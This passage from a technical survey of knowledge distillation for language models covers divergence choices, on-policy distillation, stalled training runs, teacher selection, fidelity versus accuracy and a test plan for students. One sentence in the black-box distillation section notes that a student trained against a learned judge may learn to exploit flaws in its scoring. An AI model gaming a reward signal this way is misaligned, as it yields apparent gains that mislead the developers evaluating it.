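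Small differences like these add up. If a student gives each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives each 0.00001, these tokens together add 0.23 to the reverse KL. That is more than a third of student A's total reverse KL for writing "ink" a third of the time.

This seems to conflict with Anshumann and colleagues' results, in which discarding the tail hurt the student even after they corrected the bias by pooling. But the settings differ, since a student in pretraining still has to learn which rare words are possible, while a trained student working on mathematics has mostly learned this already. Zhan and colleagues measured where the divergence comes from but did not test whether removing the tail produces a better student. Their evidence supports trying a short list of tokens in later training, but not in pretraining.

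No choice of divergence corrects misleading teacher probabilities. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that student models had written to the same question. The wrong answer had the lower reverse KL on 22% to 39% of mathematics questions, and on up to 66% of questions in a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this by only a few percentage points.

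### Different vocabularies

All these losses require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If the teacher splits "teapot" into "tea" and "pot" while the student has a single token for it, the teacher makes two predictions where the student makes one. Even where both models split the text the same way, token number 500 may be "tea" for one model and a comma for the other.

A developer could sort each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compare the sorted lists. This would teach the student how uncertain to be, but not which tokens should get which probabilities. A student that gave "ink" 0.49 and "tea" 0.02 would perfectly match the teacher in the tea-and-coffee example. A developer could also compare the probability each model gives a complete response, since both can score the same text even if they split it into different tokens. That provides one number per response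 instead of thousands per token. The simplest solution is to choose a teacher from the student's own model family, or to train on the teacher's text alone.

### When only text is available

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on the teacher's responses as the standard approach with black-box access, and proposes a learned judge to replace the teacher's missing probabilities. The judge is a model trained to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and the student is trained with reinforcement learning to get higher scores from it. The judge has to keep training as the student improves, or the student may learn to exploit flaws in its scoring.

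A proxy teacher is an open model that first learns to imitate a closed teacher and then supplies probabilities to the student. *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the proxy. On most tests, students did better with the closed teacher's text and the proxy's probabilities together than with either the text alone or an open teacher's probabilities. Students that learned only from the proxy did worse, and skipping the imitation stage reduced the gain. The method requires training and running a large extra model.

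When the training text is fixed, students lose surprisingly little by not having the teacher's probabilities. In Gu and colleagues' table, using forward KL to match those probabilities on human answers beat training on the teacher's text by at most 1.7 points, and it scored a point lower with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT student. In most of Kim and Rush's tests, translation students did better with the teacher's text than with its word-by-word probabilities. The gap is wider when the student also learns from its own writing. MiniLLM, which needs the teacher's probabilities to score that writing, beat training on the teacher's text by 1.2 to 9.7 points.

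## Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation trains the student on text the student writes itself, and the teacher scores every token. In the best-known comparison, it beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. Its advantage over training on the teacher's text is much less certain. Training runs also often stall, especially when the teacher is just a larger model trained the same way as the student.

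### How errors build up

A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from errors, so a mistake leaves it with a prefix unlike any in its training. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each token, the chance that it is still on the path is 0.99^200, or 13%, after 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 tokens.

A mistake does little harm if the student can recover from it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn to drive or play video games by copying an expert. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would meet, its expected total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The excess can grow with the square of T because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at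 every later step.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a learner that always recovers immediately makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. A learner that never recovers spends an average of 4.9 steps off the path in 100 and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of steps off the path.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and records the situations it reaches. The expert labels each with the right action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is measured in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length T. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T and the method gains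 nothing. For a language model the expert is the teacher, and teachers often can't recover from a student's mistakes.

### One training step

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, gave the method its current form, Generalized Knowledge Distillation or GKD. An earlier method, ImitKD, had mixed student-written text with fixed text. Agarwal and colleagues also trained on the student's text alone. Each update works as follows:

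1. The student writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing itself, so this is quick.
3. The software measures the divergence between the two models' probabilities at each position and averages the results.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce that average, and the adjusted student writes the next batch.

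In pseudocode:

```
for each batch of prompts:
    if random number between 0 and 1 <= λ:
        responses = student writes answers
    else:
        responses = fixed answers from the dataset
    for each position in each response:
        p = student's next-token probabilities
        q = teacher's next-token probabilities
    loss = average divergence between p and q
    adjust the student to reduce the loss
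```

Training is fully on-policy when λ is 1 and is ordinary distillation on fixed text when λ is 0. The update treats the responses as fixed, so unlike MiniLLM, it ignores how a token affects later prefixes.

Many recent versions save memory by scoring only the token the student wrote:

score = log( q(a) / p(a) )

The score is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Its average over tokens sampled from the student is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Song and Zheng point out that a negative score lowers a token's probability without identifying a better token. Suppose the student gives "ink" a probability of 0.32, "tea" 0.67 and "coffee" 0.01, while the teacher gives them 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. If the student writes "ink", its score is log(0.02 / 0.32), or −2.77. The update then changes the logits in proportion to −1.89 for "ink", +1.86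 for "tea" and only +0.03 for "coffee", even though the teacher gives "coffee" by far the highest probability.

Even so, scoring only the token the student sampled at each position may be enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that this worked about as well as comparing the student's 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Comparing only the most likely token was clearly worse.

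### Gains and costs

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77, 250 and 800 million, all of which had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning. On average, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on news summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics.

The underlying differences are smaller than these multiples suggest. In translation, the teacher scored 28.0 BLEU and the smallest student started at 25.6, so closing the entire gap would have gained only 2.4 points. More strikingly, the smallest student did better with 5% of the news articles and no human summaries than with fixed text and the full dataset.

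Alibaba's Qwen3 models made the method popular for reasoning. Their small models learn in two phases, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. The student first trains on the teachers' responses to acquire basic reasoning, then writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this second phase with reinforcement learning from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point:

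| Second phase | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

In *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines Lab, Lu (2025) attributes the efficiency to denser feedback. In chess terms, reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen3 recipe and, according to Li and colleagues, also needed only a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning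 requires.

As in DeepSeek's comparison, the saving depends on already having a teacher. The Qwen3 table also doesn't include a student trained for another 1,800 hours on the teacher's text, so it can't show whether training on the student's own text caused the gain.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran that comparison. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic game called Countdown, then distilled each into a 1-billion-parameter student. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of KL, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

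In these experiments, the learning rate affected the student's existing abilities far more than the source of the training text did, though supporters of on-policy training also expect it to preserve those abilities. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate, whichever model had written the text. Training on the student's own text did give better results on harder versions of Countdown than those used in training, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

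This benefit is much smaller than the argument about accumulating errors suggests. A pretrained model was presumably trained on plenty of text in which people make mistakes and correct them, so it may recover from its own errors better than the theory's worst case. Piskorz and colleagues found the same broad pattern on tasks that need longer reasoning.

On-policy training takes a lot of compute because the student has to write new responses throughout training, and no other student can reuse them. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one ordinary on-policy update took 868 seconds on two Nvidia B200 processors. Replacing the single teacher with three scoring models added only 20% to that time, because most of it was spent writing the responses.

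### Several teachers for one student

A developer can also use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. Separate copies of a model first learn mathematics, programming or other skills, usually by reinforcement learning. A single student then answers prompts from all these fields, and each specialist scores the answers in its own field. Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia used it for Nemotron-Cascade 2, both described in 2026 reports.

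The student doesn't have to learn every skill by its own trial and error, and the developer can improve one specialist without retraining the others. But Song and Zheng warn that good specialists don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. The developer has to decide which teacher scores the student's attempt at a prompt that spans two fields, and how to stop progress in one field from undoing progress in another.

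Specialists that start as copies of the student also have an advantage over larger teachers, because a student can usually match them much more closely.

### Runs that stall

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues compared seven student-teacher pairs over 200 updates in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026). In this table, the first group learned programming and the other two learned mathematics. "RL" marks a teacher that had additional reinforcement learning.

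| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain, points | Share of gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | The student itself after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| | Qwen3, 14 billion | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | The student itself after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| | R1 student, 7 billion, after RL | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| | R1 student, 7 billion | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |
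| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion, after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| | Qwen3, 4 billion | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |

With every larger teacher, the loss stopped falling while the student and teacher still disagreed substantially. One of these runs nevertheless produced the biggest gain in accuracy, so a stalled loss did not always mean a poor result. Reinforcement learning also made the larger teachers more useful, although the students still couldn't match them closely.

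Zhao and colleagues measured the learning signal as

μ = (gradient norm)² / (2 × loss)

The gradient norm is the overall strength of the correction to the student's parameters, so μ measures that strength relative to the remaining mismatch. With larger teachers, μ fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss was left.

The researchers have no firm explanation for this. They proved that a student can approach a teacher whose parameters are close enough to its own, as long as the differences lie mostly in directions that strongly affect its predictions. The parameters of the two teachers made from the students differed from the students' by only 0.03% and 0.5%. On-policy distillation changed every student's parameters by less than 0.1%, so it may be unable to make the larger changes needed to match a bigger teacher. But the parameters changed by similar amounts in stalled and successful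 runs, so the size of the change alone can't explain why some runs stalled.

### Teachers that mislead after a wrong start

DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested something close to this. They took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens at mathematics problems, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 student tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Attempts that long tend to be on hard problems or to have already gone wrong, so the teacher's lead may shrink more slowly on typical attempts.

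In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained student models only on problems those models often failed. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 904 such problems. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy fell in all eight set-ups the researchers counted. They suggest that a teacher given a flawed solution predicts how that solution would continue, which reinforces the mistake.

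The "eight out of eight" result is weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the eight set-ups had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. Of the others, only five are closely matched, and five results would all point the same way by chance about 6% of the time. In three repeats of one set-up, accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points on a test with only 30 problems.

The choice of teacher could also explain the failure. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports slightly larger gains from problems both models got wrong than from problems both got right. Its teachers included models with additional reinforcement learning as well as ordinary larger models. Yang and colleagues used an ordinary 4-billion-parameter teacher, a kind that had also done poorly for Zhao and colleagues.

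Problems the student never solves are still a poor choice for most of the training set. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) notes that on these problems the student needs to see choices it has never tried, but the standard method corrects only the choices it makes. The teacher's own solutions can supply the missing ones.

A teacher can fail even when its scores separate right attempts from wrong ones, which is the criterion *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends for choosing one. Li and colleagues found that a correct attempt had a higher average score than an incorrect one 73% of the time with a teacher that worked and 75% of the time with one that failed. Averages over whole attempts may hide differences at individual tokens.

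### Instability and long answers

Longer responses provide more tokens to learn from, but the last tokens follow the least reliable prefixes. Li and colleagues tested response limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. Training collapsed late in the run with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the student's uncertainty first became unusually high near the end of its responses, then spread towards the beginning.

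In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student improved on logic puzzles, collapsed midway through training and then partly recovered. A developer who looked only at the final score would have missed the collapse and perhaps a better version saved before it.

Training on its own attempts can also make the student's answers much longer. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student whose responses grew to about 12,000 tokens before levelling off. Its accuracy rose too, so the extra length wasn't all waste, but answers that long offset some of the saving from using a smaller model.

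### Does the student learn from the teacher?

Ding and Zhang argue that much of the improvement comes from the student suppressing its own unlikely tokens, which doesn't require a teacher. They checked the teacher's scores on the final answers to 500 mathematics problems, using one right and one wrong attempt at each. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave a score with the wrong sign 30.6% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter teacher did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, because it gave negative scores to almost every answer, right or wrong.

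Training only on attempts with wrongly signed scores worked about as well as training on all attempts. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens that the student had found least likely. The student improved about as much as it did with on-policy distillation. Their final method, On-Policy Self-Adaptation, varies the score from −0.5 to −1, with the strongest penalties where the student is most uncertain.

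Ding and Zhang switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, called thinking mode, during training. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions:

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter student | Thinking mode in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 9.6 |
| On-policy distillation | Off | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Off | 24.8 |
| On-Policy Self-Adaptation | Off | 35.8 |
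| None | On | 35.2 |
| On-Policy Self-Adaptation | On | 40.7 |

The teacher-free method brought the student almost exactly to the level it could already reach with thinking mode on. It also made the student write more words such as "wait" and "but", which often begin a correction. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restoring long reasoning that the student had already learned. With thinking mode on, the method's gain was much smaller, at 5.5 points.

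The measure of wrong scores is also narrow because it covers only the final answer. A teacher given a flawed solution may reasonably predict the wrong answer it leads to, but its scores on the earlier steps could still be useful.

Li and colleagues offer the best evidence that the teacher matters. They distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student from two teachers with similar scores in mathematics. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher, a copy of itself that had been trained with reinforcement learning. It didn't improve with the second, the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the first. If only the student's own unlikely tokens mattered, both teachers should have helped.

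They then reversed the successful experiment, using the copy trained with reinforcement learning as the student and its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the student fell to about the same level. A general penalty on unlikely tokens is unlikely to return a model so precisely to its teacher's ability.

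Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer something the student hasn't already learned. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' lists of most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. Training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on the student's full list, so the student's probabilities mostly shifted among tokens to which both models already gave high probability.

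*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* supports part of each argument. A teacher with additional reinforcement learning helped even when it solved none of the training problems, while one trained in the same way as the student didn't help even when it solved them all. The teacher therefore doesn't need to answer correctly, as Ding and Zhang's results suggest, but the choice of teacher still matters. The student probably learns how the teacher works through a problem, which fits *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026).

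### Starting a run and watching it

These results support the following order of work:

1. **Measure what the student can already do.** Test it with thinking mode on and a generous limit on length. If that matches the target, training may be unnecessary.
2. **Choose a related teacher with new skills.** A copy of the student after reinforcement learning is the safest choice. For a larger teacher, have it finish some of the student's partial attempts. If it rarely does better than the student, its scores are unlikely to help.
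3. **Consider starting with the teacher's text.** Li and colleagues trained a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on 200,000 teacher responses first, and the later on-policy phase worked much better. Zhao and colleagues saw no benefit in two runs, perhaps because their students had already learned to answer questions. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) used a smaller first phase of 20,000 solutions, followed by 50,000 new prompts with four attempts at each.
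4. **Match the prompts to the teacher.** Merely using the wording from the teacher's own training improved Li and colleagues' results. Using the same problems helped too, but made the student's answers less varied, so they suggest mixing in others. Most problems should be ones the student solves at least sometimes.
5. **Begin with short responses and small updates.** A limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens is a reasonable start. Zhao and colleagues used 64 prompts per update and a learning rate of one in a million. One attempt per prompt worked about as well as eight.
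6. **Run a control without the teacher.** Give the student's least likely tokens a fixed negative score for the same number of updates. If this does as well, the teacher isn't worth its cost.

During the run, no single reading is enough:

| Reading | Good sign | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the models' 16 likeliest tokens | Rises steadily | Flat from the start, or a sudden drop |
| Difference between the models' entropies | Narrows | Stays wide |
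| Learning signal, μ | Declines gradually as the loss falls | Falls tenfold with most of the loss left |
| Gradient norm and student's entropy | No sudden jumps | Both spike, especially late in the run |
| Accuracy on problems kept out of training | Rises | Falls while the loss also falls |
| Response length | Levels off below the limit | Keeps growing without better accuracy |

Low overlap at the start is a reason to try training on the teacher's text first. If the overlap drops suddenly later, the developer should return to an earlier saved version and shorten the responses. If the loss is flat, the developer should check accuracy before stopping, since Zhao and colleagues' most improved student came from a run with a stalled loss.

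## Testing the student against its teacher

A student can write like its teacher and agree with it on most questions but still lack much of its ability. Human raters often miss this gap, and the distillation loss can fall while the gap remains. Developers can detect it using tests with known answers and a few extra models for comparison.

### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several teams trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models almost matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own students on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. The students were a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and two LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

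About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The benchmark results were very different. Gudibande and colleagues tested the students on MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions) and HumanEval (programming). Training on more ChatGPT output did not improve the students' scores and sometimes lowered them, while starting from a larger LLaMA model raised them.

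The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. This table compares LLaMA's answers, before and after training, with ChatGPT's. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, so it shows the closest match expected of a student.

| Measure | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
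| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong, but a rater would need to know the subject to notice. The researchers had also left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings didn't cover one of the areas in which the students had failed to improve.

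Training on a single kind of question worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, then trained new students on only those. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Training | 7-billion student | 13-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

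The narrow training closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. Some of this gain may come from answer format, because Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, which favours a student that has learned to answer in a few words over one that has learned to chat. This could also explain part of the drop after broad training.

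Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a thousandth as much text can't make up for a weaker base model. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating closed models.

### What later students changed

Later students, such as DeepSeek's distilled models, overturned the part of this verdict about problem solving and programming. DeepSeek used nearly 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason, since *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* got strong results from only 920 problems. The base models were also much better by then, and the teachers' text now included long reasoning. The advice to improve base models has therefore held up better than the claim that imitation is a false promise.

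Style and ability are also harder to separate in reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in the distilled model's solutions and almost absent from those of a model trained only by reinforcement learning. Unlike ChatGPT's lists and summaries, which add nothing to a student's knowledge, this habit of reconsidering may help it solve more problems.

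A student model can copy its teacher's habit of reconsidering without gaining the benefit. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they reach the length limit without answering. One did this when asked how to tell people that you study computer science without using the words "computer" or "science".

The verdict is also still right that confident, well-organised answers can mislead raters who don't know the subject, and that distillation transfers facts poorly. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* found poor transfer of facts even with a recent method.

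The overall gap between open and closed models has become small. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. How much of that progress came from distillation is disputed, especially for Chinese models.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. "Distillation" has a loose meaning in this debate and now usually refers to black-box distillation, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

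Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) and found that using US models to train Chinese ones had spread from research into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

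A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan likewise described how Chinese companies had used algorithms and engineering to make up for scarce computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives a model a good start and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning.

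There is a similar disagreement about the quality of the resulting models. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that covertly distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, much as Gudibande and colleagues had found. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

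Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Copying would produce a persistent lag, but so would slower independent progress. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same model trained with and without American models' outputs, which only the developers could easily run.

### Agreement is not accuracy

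Fidelity measures how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, whether or not the predictions are correct. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions on which both give the same answer. The average forward KL on new inputs gives more detail by comparing the probabilities the two models assign.

High agreement can arise without any distillation. If a student is right on a share s of questions and its teacher on a share t, then

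lowest possible agreement = s + t − 1

highest possible agreement = 1 − |s − t|

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three models trained separately, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of questions, while the 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The 75% model looks like a better copy of the 95% model only because it is more accurate.

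They therefore used a control, a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the first teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. In their image experiments, the control was often almost as close to the first teacher as that teacher's own student was.

Stanton and colleagues also asked why students fail to match their teachers. They distilled a small image classifier, ResNet-20, into another network with the same architecture. The teacher's own parameters would have been a perfect solution for the student, so a lack of capacity could not explain any mismatch. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, rising to 83% after 5,000 passes.

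The student's starting parameters mattered most. Stanton and colleagues tried starting the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's trained ones. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, the student ended up matching the teacher poorly, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the parameters the teacher had before its own training made no difference. They concluded that optimisation, the process of adjusting the parameters, was failing to find a solution that existed.

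These were small networks, but the language models in Zhao and colleagues' on-policy runs also stalled far from their larger teachers. Limited capacity could be part of the reason in the language models' case.

A poor match is not always bad. When teacher and student had the same shape, the student could be more accurate than its teacher, and a closer match then lowered its accuracy. With a group of three networks as the teacher, a closer match helped slightly. The same thing happened with text. These are the results for a small network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative:

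| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

When the teacher was a group of models, the student that matched it most closely was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best reflected how often it was right, though it was not always the most accurate. Fidelity therefore matters when a product relies on the student's confidence, for instance to decide which questions to pass to a person.

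### Agreement in mathematics

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between agreement with the teacher and performance in Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They report no significant correlation in mathematics, but their detailed results show a negative correlation on all six mathematics tests, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, which was significant on MultiArith and SVAMP.

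"Performance" in these correlations probably means the improvement from distillation. Ramesh and colleagues find that it has a strong negative correlation with student size, which makes sense for improvement but not for accuracy. The correlations also can't mean that accurate students generally disagree with accurate teachers, because the same paper reports agreement as high as 94.5% on MultiArith, and two models that agree that often can differ in accuracy by at most 5.5 points. If "performance" does mean improvement, agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to how much a student has gained.

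They also compared the written reasoning of teachers and students by counting shared words and phrases. This overlap had no significant link with performance on any of the six tests. That is weak evidence about the reasoning itself, because two correct solutions can use different words.

The students still depended on their teachers' guidance, even though they did not become close copies of them. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, the mathematics accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

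Text similarity is an even less reliable measure for open-ended answers. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), researchers trained each GPT-2 student on text from one of five teachers, then tried to identify that teacher by comparing outputs. Neither shared vocabulary nor a standard measure of similar meaning reliably identified it. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a stricter test that measures how well an examiner with a limited number of questions can tell student and teacher apart.

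### When imitation improves and the task does not

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a case in which the teacher is missing part of the task. They separate two errors:

imitation error = ½ × average of (teacher − student)²

true error = ½ × average of (truth − student)²

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, the teacher gives 8 and the student gives 6. If we measure error as half the squared difference, the student's imitation error (against the teacher) is 2 and its true error (against the right answer) is 8. As training moves the student to 8, the imitation error falls to zero but the true error only falls to 2. A student that started at 9 would get worse, because its true error would rise from 0.5 to 2 as it learned to copy the teacher.

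The gap between the two errors is

true error − imitation error = ½ × average of (truth − teacher)² + average of (truth − teacher)(teacher − student)

For a perfect copy, the last term is zero and the gap equals the teacher's own error.

Hara and Hino then studied small idealised networks in which a hidden factor affects the truth but not the teacher. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the true error but leaves the imitation error unchanged throughout training. A developer who watched only the distillation loss would therefore see the same curve however much the teacher was missing. In their simulations, larger students copied the teacher much better, but the gap hardly changed.

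The result depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. A student can average out scattered errors, which is how some students in earlier experiments outperformed their teachers, but it can't recover something that never appears in the teacher's answers. Unlike the networks in those experiments, language models also have knowledge from their own pretraining, which may include things the teacher lacks. Close imitation could then do harm, and the failed on-policy runs of Yang and colleagues may be an example.

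Hara and Hino recommend a better teacher when imitation succeeds but the task fails, and a larger student when imitation itself fails. Stanton and colleagues' experiments add another possibility, that a student of adequate size has simply been trained badly. Comparing agreement on training prompts with agreement on new ones helps narrow down the cause:

| Agreement on training prompts | Agreement on new prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Likely problem |
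|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Too low | The teacher lacks part of the task |
| High | Low | Too low | The training prompts are too few or too unlike the new ones |
| Low | Low | Too low | The student is too small, or its training has stalled |
| Low | Low | Good enough | None for accuracy, but the student's confidence needs its own test |

### A test plan

Each of these six checks catches a failure that the others can miss:

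1. Look for leaked test items before training. Otherwise a student may score well because it has memorised the answers. Leaks can come from the developer's prompts or from a teacher that saw the test in its own training and repeats it when asked to write practice questions. Gudibande and colleagues dropped any rating prompt whose BLEU overlap with a training example was above 20%. Such a filter misses rewording and translation, so the tests should include some questions written after the training data was collected.

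2. Measure the pre-distillation baseline. This reveals a student that distillation has made worse, as happened to most of those that Kajitsuka and colleagues retested. The prompt, the limit on answer length and the scoring must be the same before and after. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares teachers, students and the students' original models on the same six reasoning tasks, which also shows whether a high score was there from the start.

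3. Train a second student on plain labels. Use the same starting model, questions and number of updates, but take the answers from people or an existing dataset. If it does as well, the improvement came from practising the task and the teacher added nothing. In mathematics, Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation beat this kind of training by 10.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student but by only 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

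4. Test tasks outside the training data. This catches a student that has improved only on the kind of question it practised, or has lost other abilities along the way. *Imprinting* (2026) offers a good design. Its students trained on some of the science and engineering questions in a broad exam. The researchers then tested them on 1,131 unused questions from the same subjects and, separately, on 5,753 questions from eight subjects that were not in the training data.

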